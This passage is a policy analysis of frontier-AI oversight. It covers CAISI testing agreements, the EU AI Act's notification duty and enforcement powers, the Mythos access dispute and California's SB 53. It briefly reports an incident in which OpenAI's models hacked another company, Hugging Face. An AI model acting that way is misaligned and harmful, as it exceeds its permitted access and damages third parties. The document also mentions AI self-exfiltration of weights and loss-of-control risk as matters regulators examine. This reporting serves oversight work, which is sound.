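The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renegotiated the earlier agreements under the Trump administration. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

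These agreements give the government better information than the survey did in one respect, because CAISI tests the models itself, while Section 4.2 produced companies' accounts of their own tests. Developers often give CAISI versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, which shows what a model could do for someone who got past them. But a company can decline to sign. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original two agreements left out other leading developers and did not provide for publishing the results. CAISI also concentrates on what a model can do, so its work does not replace the order's questions about planned training runs and computing clusters.

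Trump extended the voluntary approach in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before other outside partners receive it. Classified tests of a model's ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks determine which models qualify. These tests fit the risk better than a count of operations does, but developers can't check for themselves whether a model meets a classified threshold, as they could with the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review will have gaps if major developers don't take part or if the criteria are too narrow.

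The terms of the review are not public either. A White House official told reporters on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The non-profit is suing four federal bodies for the text and the names of the participants. Its complaint gives one side of the dispute, but the Congressional Research Service independently mentions one event it describes, in which the government made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

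According to Protect Democracy, BIS issued that directive on 12 June 2026 under an export-control power it had never used to restrict access to an AI model. Within ninety minutes, people around the world lost access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. BIS later let a limited group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, but did not publish their names or how the government had chosen them. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

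## Notifying the EU AI Office of a model with systemic risk

The EU made reporting a permanent duty, which it never became under the American order. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to tell the European Commission about each new general-purpose model whose training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, usually before they finish training it. The Commission confirms that providers have sent it information, but it has not said how many notices it received, who sent them or which models they covered.

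### When the two weeks start

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

The two-week deadline in Article 52 starts when the model meets this condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". Companies plan large training runs in advance, so they usually know before the condition is met, and the notice can be due before training ends, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. The European Commission also encourages providers to cooperate informally with the AI Office during training.

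Article 52 does not specify how certain a company must be before it "knows". Engineers may plan a training run months before anyone approves the budget, and companies cancel or shrink some of their plans. It seems sensible to treat a company as knowing once it has approved a budget and a chip reservation, but a provider could argue for a later date.

The duty to notify in Article 52 depends on a model's capabilities, which compute is only presumed to indicate. Read literally, Article 52 would cover a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP if it matched the best in the world. In practice, the Commission does not expect notice of any model below 10^25 FLOP unless it has designated the model itself. This makes the rule easy to apply, but the AI Office has to find unusually efficient models on its own.

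Most providers' notices consist mainly of a compute estimate. Article 52 does not require test results, planned safeguards or a release date, so officials learn from a notice that a large model is coming but not whether it is dangerous. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers contact the AI Office through a dedicated email address, and the office has practical guidance for them.

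The law covers models that a company places on the EU market. A model used only internally counts as placed on the market if its use is essential to a product or service that the company provides to others in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. Models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research are exempt. The law is less clear about a company that keeps its strongest model in-house to help its engineers. The company could argue that the model is not essential to any product, and that it owes no notice until it plans a release.

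### A worked example

Suppose a company approves a training run on 2 March 2026 and estimates that it will take 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It has reserved 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, these perform about 6.8 × 10^23 operations a day, so the run will pass 10^25 FLOP after about 15 days and finish after about 58.

| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The company approves the run and knows that it will pass 10^25 FLOP |
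| 16 March | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 1 April | Training starts |
| 15 April | The total passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 29 May | Pre-training ends |
| 1 September | The company releases the model in the EU |

The notice is due 16 days before training starts and more than five months before the release. If the company could wait until the model had crossed the threshold, the deadline would be about six weeks later, on 29 April. A company that claimed it could not be sure until training began would have until 15 April. BIS's proposed quarterly schedule would also have allowed until 15 April, for a run above the American threshold.

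The AI Office gets much less warning when a model passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold late. Suppose the company had planned a run of only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, sent no notice, and released the model in the EU on 1 June. On 10 July it approves a round of reinforcement learning that will add 3 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The company then has until 24 July to notify the Commission, although people in the EU have been using the model since June.

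### Contesting the presumption

A provider can argue in its notification that its model should not have systemic-risk status even though it passed the threshold. Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model keeps its status and the provider must still meet the duties that come with it.

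A provider's most direct argument against the presumption of systemic risk is that its model is weaker than the training compute suggests. The Commission says a provider may rebut the presumption with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Safeguards generally don't help because, in the Commission's view, they reduce a model's systemic risk but don't eliminate it. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still have the knowledge.

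In the worked example, the provider must notify by 16 March, before it has a model to test, so it can only predict how the model will perform. The Commission may therefore consider evidence that arrives after the notice, take the uncertainty into account, and set conditions for returning to the case.

Contesting a model's classification does not suspend the provider's duties. They apply from the moment the model meets the condition and end only if the Commission accepts the provider's argument, from the date it does so. If a model met the condition on 15 April and the Commission accepted the argument on 1 October, the provider would still have had to assess and mitigate the model's risks between those dates. A provider that expects to replace its model within a year may decide that a challenge isn't worth the effort.

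Even so, good cases for contesting a systemic-risk classification should become more common. The most advanced models keep improving while the threshold stays at 10^25, so a model just above the threshold falls further behind them each year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. Many of these are unlikely to match the best models, though a provider with better training methods might get close with much less compute.

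No contested case appears to have become public by early December 2026. There may have been none, or the Commission may be handling them in confidence.

### Designation without a notice

The Commission can itself designate a model as having systemic risk if the provider failed to give notice. According to DATUREX's *Recital 113*, a copy of the law's explanatory note on this point, the Commission can also do so if nobody had previously known the model's status.

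The recital text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* lists criteria for designating a model below the threshold, including the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and other users, the types of input and output, the level of autonomy and the tools the model can use. Some of these concern a model's reach more than its intelligence, so a model with modest test scores could qualify because many businesses depend on it.

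A provider that disagrees with such a designation can ask the Commission to reassess it, but no sooner than six months after the decision. The request must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

The Commission can designate a model that its provider has not reported, but it has to learn about the model first. One source is the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the *EU AI Act*, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must state the panel's reasons. Employees are another possible source, through the secure whistleblower channel that the AI Office opened when enforcement began.

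The panel was supposed to be especially useful in the first year, when the Commission could not yet compel companies to answer questions. In mid-2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to investigate possible violations until its own powers took effect. But the Commission was still recruiting the experts that September. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced the start of enforcement, says the 60-member panel had "recently" held its first meeting. Members could perhaps have raised concerns before that meeting, but the panel probably contributed little during the first year.

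The Commission does not appear to have announced designating any model. This is weak evidence about compliance, because providers may have given notice of every model they should have, or the AI Office may have resolved missing notices privately.

### Models released before August 2025

The duty to notify took effect on 2 August 2025. A provider that placed a model on the EU market before that date has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The Commission's power to punish violations began on 2 August 2026, and press reports sometimes confused these dates. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) gave companies' deadline to comply as August 2026, although the duties applied to new models from August 2025.

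The longer deadline also covers new versions of old models, because versions built on the same pre-training run count as the same model. Suppose a company released a model in June 2025, trained it much further with reinforcement learning, and sold the result under a new name in October 2026. The company would still have until August 2027 for the new product. A competitor that started a new pre-training run for its own October 2026 release would have had to notify the AI Office before training began, even if the two products were equally capable.

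The Commission accepts that this can happen and says the transition may still apply to a release "happening now". It chose the broad definition because developers change their models constantly and it could not find a good way to determine when a modified model becomes a new one. The definition gives providers certainty, but it gives them a reason to keep building on an old pre-training run for as long as they can.

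Outsiders often can't tell which deadline applies, because developers don't always disclose which pre-training run a product came from. In July 2025 the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models that the systemic-risk duties cover. They described all three as already on the EU market, in a statement reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The three models therefore qualify for the 2027 deadline, and their providers may not have had to notify the Commission of them yet.

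This also makes the number of notices hard to interpret. One notice can cover several products with different names, and some widely used models above 10^25 FLOP may not require a notice until 2027.

### What is known about the notices

The European Commission's clearest statement about the first year is in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It says that providers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission and manage their models' risks, and that the AI Office has "therefore received information" and held talks with them. Some of that information was probably formal notices, but the statement would also be true if companies had mostly sent safety documents under the Code of Practice. It names no company and gives no number, not even a rough range like the one BIS published.

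A member of the European Parliament submitted a written question to the Commission about its staff and technical ability to supervise advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A similar question about the number of notices might get a useful answer, since a total would reveal little about any one company.

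There are hints that providers were slow to share information. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes an official as saying in March 2026 that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones had hesitated. The official's example was the public summary of training data, a separate duty, so the remark does not show that any company failed to notify. The European Commission has also called notification "straightforward" and said that it expects notices "without any further delay", which could mean that some were already late or could be just a firm reminder.

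The AI Office evidently has its own view of which companies provide systemic-risk models. Mätzler reports that when it sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, it asked those providers additional questions. The Office could have identified them from notices, public estimates or its earlier talks.

Virkkunen would not name the companies that had received the requests, confirming only that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She added that the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them for months. A company may therefore have received a request even though it had notified, or received none even though it has large models.

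Public evidence of systemic-risk status is strongest for OpenAI. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI told the EU under the AI Act about an incident in which its models hacked another company, Hugging Face. Only providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, so OpenAI presumably accepts that at least one of its models is in that category. But an incident report is separate from the notice a provider sends about a new model, so it does not prove that OpenAI sent such a notice.

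Most of the leading developers have probably notified the AI Office of at least one model. Filing a notice takes very little effort, the office already talks to them regularly, and since August 2026 a company that fails to notify has risked a fine. This is a guess based on their incentives. Article 52 does not stop a company from announcing its own notice, so any of them could say publicly whether it has filed one for its models.

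### The missing list

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, sixteen months after the duties began, the Commission does not appear to have published one. Its announcement on the start of enforcement described the scientific panel, a new adviser and several reporting tools, but did not mention the list.

The Commission may not have violated the law by delaying the list, since the law sets no deadline for it. The Commission must also protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. This is a good reason to leave out models still in training, because naming one could reveal a product its developer had not announced. Even for a released model, an entry might reveal that training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which some developers prefer not to disclose. For a leading model, this seems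 to reveal little, since most observers would assume it anyway.

Officials have been reluctant to discuss even models already in use. At a press briefing on 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, the Commission would not tell journalists which model versions were available in the EU, according to the German news site heise, cited by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

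The list would help companies that modify other firms' models. When such a company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, it becomes a provider if its modification uses more than about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other model. A company that uses 10^24 FLOP to adapt a model whose training compute is secret would be below the first limit but above the second, so it would need to know the model's status to tell whether the law applies to its own work.

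Providers of ordinary open-source models do not have to give technical documentation to companies that build products on them, but providers of open-source models with systemic risk do. Without a list of systemic-risk models, a small company may not know that it has a right to the documents.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The public record is much better on the Code of Practice, because signing it is public. The Code sets out one way to meet the AI Act's duties. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the one on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

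Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed any of it. The Commission says that "most of the relevant providers" have signed, but not how many it considers relevant.

Refusing to sign the Code does not exempt a company from the law. Meta has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties, and explain to the Commission why its methods are adequate. X can rely on the Code for its safety duties but needs another way to show that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. One advantage of signing is that the Commission said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they could not carry out every commitment immediately, and would help them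 comply fully.

That allowance was for the more complex duties, such as risk assessment, and the Commission did not extend it to notification. The Code covers how a provider meets its continuing duties under Articles 53 and 55. The duty to notify comes from Article 52 and applies whether or not the provider has signed. A company signs the Code once, but it must send a separate notice for each new model that will pass the threshold. If a signatory starts a new pre-training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, it has two weeks to notify, as Meta would.

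A signature is also weak evidence that a company has a model to report, because the Commission lets potential future providers sign before they have trained anything near 10^25 FLOP. Meta's refusal to sign the Code doesn't suggest that it has ignored Article 52, since it could still have reported every model on time. A company that signed all three chapters could also have missed a deadline.

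## How the EU AI Office supervised and questioned developers

A provider's notice to the AI Office contains little more than a model's expected training compute. To learn whether the provider is managing the model's risks, officials have to read its documents, question it or test the model. In the first year they relied on documents and private talks, because they could not yet punish anyone. They gained formal powers on 2 August 2026 and sent their first formal questions three weeks later. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have ordered a model evaluation, opened formal proceedings or fined a developer.

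### The year without penalties

During that year, Article 55 already required providers of new systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office. It did not require them to send the office their risk assessments.

Companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice also promised to write a safety framework, plus a model report for every systemic-risk model, and to give both to the AI Office. The model report covers the risks the company considered, the tests it ran and the safeguards it chose. It is normally due by the time the company releases the model, so officials may first read about the tests when people are already using the model.

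Officials discussed this material with companies in what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". It says the talks serve to assess compliance, clarify questions and improve how providers assess and mitigate systemic risks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's approach that year as "very cooperative". The Commission has not said how many dialogues it held. They may have improved safety, but the public record contains no example of a company that changed its practices because of one.

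Cooperation was uneven. According to Bertuzzi, an official complained in March 2026 that larger providers hesitated to share information. The official also wanted companies to prepare more actively for the rules, although the office could not yet enforce them. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data, but Euractiv reported that many had published no summary or only one with little detail.

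This shows that some companies were willing to neglect a clear legal duty while there was no penalty. The same companies did not necessarily withhold safety documents. A training-data summary can help copyright holders sue, which gives a company a reason to keep it vague that doesn't apply to most risk assessments.

### The dispute over access to Mythos

A more public test of voluntary cooperation began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected technology and security companies, through its Project Glasswing programme. Britain's AI Security Institute could test the model directly, but EU authorities could not, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

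The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament on 6 May that the office had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained access to the model. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that she also said the model showed significant capabilities "in our analysis". Without access, that analysis must have relied on what Anthropic and outside testers had reported.

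That month George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with similar skills. He presented the offer as a way to help European institutions and utilities defend themselves. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcomed it and contrasted it with the "four to five meetings" that officials had held with Anthropic. The Decoder reported that Regnier avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic had refused a request by then or had not yet received one.

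Regnier also said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". Before then, officials arranged to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for the model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Within days Anthropic had agreed to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the decision cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

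The two sides still had to settle the terms and a secure way for ENISA to use the model. Then the US export directive of June interrupted access to Mythos 5, the version Anthropic was offering. After the government lifted the directive, Anthropic at first restored the model only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released Astra only a week earlier.

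Anthropic agreed in principle in June to give ENISA access, two months before the Commission could compel it, and the Commission has not said that it later used its legal power to demand access. The approach of that power may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, but so may pressure from the European Parliament, where 30 members had called for ENISA to get the model. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* therefore seems too generous in presenting the testing as one of the first clear examples of the system that the AI Act was meant to create.

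Techzine reports that ENISA may use Mythos only for defence, which would include finding flaws in European systems so that their owners can fix them. To supervise Anthropic, the AI Office instead needs to know whether the company tested the model properly and whether its safeguards work. ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither side has said which safeguards were active in the version ENISA is testing. Results from a heavily restricted version could make the underlying model look safer than it is.

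### The powers since August 2026

The Commission now has five main powers over providers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's blog, WSGR Data Advisor, lists them in roughly this order of severity:

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Must state its legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluation | Test a model or appoint experts to do so | Access must suit the aims of the evaluation |
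| Required mitigation | Make the provider reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation has raised a serious, substantiated concern |
| Market restriction | Make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For serious cases |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider may first answer the preliminary findings |

The Commission can request the documents that a provider must keep under the AI Act and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

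An evaluation would have settled the argument over Mythos. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model if the provider's answers are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access it can demand, including the source code, the model's weights, the machines that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more.

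It can also make the provider turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. With those logs, a company could read the test questions and might train its model to pass them. ENISA's arrangement looks weaker, since Anthropic could choose which version to share and for what purpose.

The Commission can skip steps in the table when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can then order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a "prima facie finding" that the provider broke the law, meaning that the evidence supports this on a first look.

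Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Only then can the provider ask to see the Commission's file, and it may have to let outside lawyers and experts read the confidential parts on its behalf. The Commission can reopen a closed case, for example if the provider gave misleading information or broke a binding commitment. These procedures took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves, and set a five-year limitation period for fines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

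The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while one with €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. California's maximum is much lower, at $1 million per violation.

A large developer could lose more from being shut out of the EU market than from a fine. The largest possible fine, 3 per cent of annual turnover, equals about 11 days of worldwide sales, or about 55 days of EU sales for a company that makes a fifth of its sales there. If such a company depended on one model and the Commission kept that model off the market for three months, the company would lose more in sales than the fine.

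The European Commission does not plan to use these powers routinely. It calls dialogue "a first tool of choice" and says it may turn to the formal powers when dialogue is not enough. When it explained what would change in August 2026, it wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes", because its talks with developers would continue and perhaps intensify.

There is a reasonable case for talks over formal requests. A company's engineers know far more about its models than officials do, and they are likely to speak more openly when their words won't be used as evidence. Talks can also produce a fix in weeks, while a fine may take years and a court may overturn it. But outsiders cannot tell whether talks are productive or the company is stalling. With a formal request, the company at least faces a deadline and a risk of punishment.

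### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. They fell into two groups that press reports often ran together.

Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the main concern was how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission asked about both cybersecurity and the physical protection of the buildings and machines involved. It also wanted to know:

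- how much access developers give to outside evaluators
- what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how developers monitor the use of a model after its release

A larger group of more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The copyright and training-data duties apply to all general-purpose models, so a company could receive this request without having trained a model using close to 10^25 FLOP.

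Other accounts are less precise. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026) gives the same total and describes the questions as mostly about safety and copyright. The Commission was probably not examining the safety of all these developers, given Virkkunen's account, which fits with Mätzler's report that only providers of systemic-risk models received the additional questions on Article 55. The Commission has not said how many companies received those additional questions.

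The copyright requests are also evidence of how well the year of dialogue worked. If most of the 30 or so companies had ignored informal questions or failed to publish a training-data summary, the cooperative approach had failed with them on duties that are comparatively easy to check. It is much harder to check whether a company has protected a model's weights against a skilled thief, and a company that neglects the easier-to-check duties may well neglect that one too. However, some of the 30 may have been small firms that had never dealt with the office before.

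The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request without being fined, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. The AI Office seems to be following a similar pattern. According to Euractiv, if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Mätzler warns that the first request was "not as simple as the title may suggest", because the office expected companies to have their documents ready. It also expected them to have checked whether their models qualified as general-purpose or systemic-risk, appointed a representative, and signed the Code or found another way to comply.

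Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published any replies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. AFP describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, which the Commission does not appear to have announced. In the autumn, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents involving their AI agents. On 16 November, the AI Office also briefed an advisory group on its enforcement work, according to Uuk, whose account includes no results.

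The silence so far is weak evidence that the requests failed, because three months is not long for a first round of questions, especially when officials may need to ask for missing documents. The requests will have had a practical effect if the Commission responds to a poor answer by evaluating the model or requiring a change, or if having to describe its security leads a company to improve it.

### Who checks the answers

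The office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. In a reply to the European Parliament, Virkkunen put the safety unit's staff at more than 40, perhaps because the count was from a different date. These few dozen people have to read the safety documents, follow several fast-moving kinds of risk and prepare to test the models. According to LaCasse, Politico reported in April that some AI Office officials thought the office had too few staff and too little authority to handle a major crisis.

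The Commission has sought outside help. In 2025 it prepared a tender worth €9.08 million for technical assistance in assessing the risks of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The work came in six lots:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- wider social risks
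- software for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision

For each of the first five lots, contractors would run workshops on how harm could occur, build tests, design a standard procedure for assessing the risk and keep watching for changes. The average lot is worth about €1.5 million. The whole tender costs somewhat more than the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for the computing in a single training run of 10^25 FLOP, and far less than a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost. Testing a model costs much less than training it, so the money could pay for useful work, but the contractors must keep rebuilding their tests as models improve.

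The scientific panel, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, adds expertise more than labour. When the panel needs information from a provider for its own work, it can ask the Commission to request it. The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, but it normally has to choose other experts through an open call. Appointing panel members directly could save weeks if a dangerous model appeared suddenly. The office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who researches ways to verify and control AI systems, according to the European Commission.

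The European Commission may find it difficult to recruit independent evaluators, because few organisations can test the most advanced models well and those that can are likely to have developers as customers. Its implementing regulation requires officials to consider an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but does not automatically exclude experts who have had such contracts. The Commission will therefore sometimes have to choose between a more experienced expert and one with fewer ties to the industry.

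Even with more staff, the AI Office would start from what companies say about themselves. Three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained about this in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' "self-declarations" and that the EU should be able to verify these, including claims about compute and test results. They also call on the Commission to follow its information requests with its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

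The complaint is largely right about how supervision has worked so far. Each provider estimates its own training compute, chooses and describes most of its own tests, and decides whether an event is serious enough to report. In its August questions, the AI Office asked for more descriptions of the same kind. The Commission can fine a company for a false answer, but officials first need some independent reason to doubt the answer.

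Some of that evidence could come from outside the AI Office. Employees can use its whistleblower channel, and companies that build products on another firm's model can complain if they think the provider has broken its duties (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). Such a company might notice missing or incorrect documentation, but it is unlikely to know how the provider guards the model's weights or what it left out of a risk assessment.

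For those questions, officials need to test models and inspect security themselves, and they are still building the means to do it. The Commission's Joint Research Centre is helping to develop a secure platform for testing advanced models. Techzine says the platform should be ready by the end of 2026. Security matters because a regulator that held a copy of a powerful model's weights would become a target for thieves. Until the platform is ready, the Commission would probably have to run its most sensitive tests on the provider's own machines.

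## Publishing and filing under the California and New York frontier laws

California's SB 53 makes developers post most of their safety documents on their own websites, whereas in the EU they send most of them to the regulator. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted this difference when the law passed, in *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's similar law takes effect a year later. A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, but California does not appear to have brought a penalty case against any developer.

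### Who has to comply

A company becomes a frontier developer under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) when it starts training a foundation model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins would probably fall outside the law, however much compute it took.

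The law can cover a company before it finishes training a model, but most of the company's duties concern a "frontier model", which the law defines as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. An incident involving a partly trained model may therefore not be reportable.

The $500 million revenue test for a large developer counts the previous calendar year's revenue of the developer and its affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A laboratory with almost no sales of its own meets the test if its parent company earned $2 billion that year.

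Suppose an independent company earned $420 million in 2025. On 1 March 2026 it starts a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier developer. When it releases the model in September, it only has to publish basic facts. If it earns $700 million in 2026, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2027. The law's section on safety frameworks gives it no extra time to write one.

| Duty | Who | Deadline | Who can read the result |
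|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Since 1 January 2026; review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | Anyone |
| Basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | By release | Anyone |
| Summaries of the model's risk assessments | Large developers | By release | Anyone |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Cal OES staff who need to know |
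| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | Cal OES, which may share it with other officials |
| Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovering the risk | Police or another suitable authority |

### What developers publish

A large developer's framework must address ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased model weights, uses outside testers and handles incidents. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews the risks before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company.

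California's law "does not prescribe any particular standards", the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis legislators received shortly before the final votes. The committee wrote that developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company might satisfy the rule on outside testers by stating that it uses none.

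With a new model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model. Those developers may therefore have had little new to write.

Developers must also publish a report for a substantially modified model. Each developer's framework explains how that developer decides whether a change is substantial, so two companies could make similar updates but only one of them publish a report. Developers can redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

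Developers don't have to publish a report on a model until they make it available to others, and sharing it with outside testers doesn't count as a release. The public may therefore learn nothing about a company's most capable system while only its own staff use it.

### What developers file in confidence

The state is supposed to learn about those internal models from the quarterly summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of internal models, but the legislature replaced this with confidential summaries. The summaries must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so their content depends on how often the company does one. A company that assesses its internal models once a year would have little to summarise in the other three quarters.

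Developers send these summaries through an online portal, which they also use to report critical safety incidents. Members of the public can report incidents there too. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports and may review the public's. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, hosted by its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, describes the portal.

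An incident report has four required parts, set out in the copy of the statute at Counsel Stack:

- the date of the incident
- why it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short description
- whether it involved internal use of a model

The statute's minimum list doesn't require a developer to say what it has done to fix the problem, but Cal OES could ask for this on its form.

Some summaries of the law confuse the two deadlines. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes the 24-hour rule as a shorter deadline for notifying Cal OES. The statute requires the company to tell "an authority" suited to the incident within 24 hours, and that could be the police. It doesn't excuse the company from also reporting to Cal OES within 15 days, so a careful company would do both.

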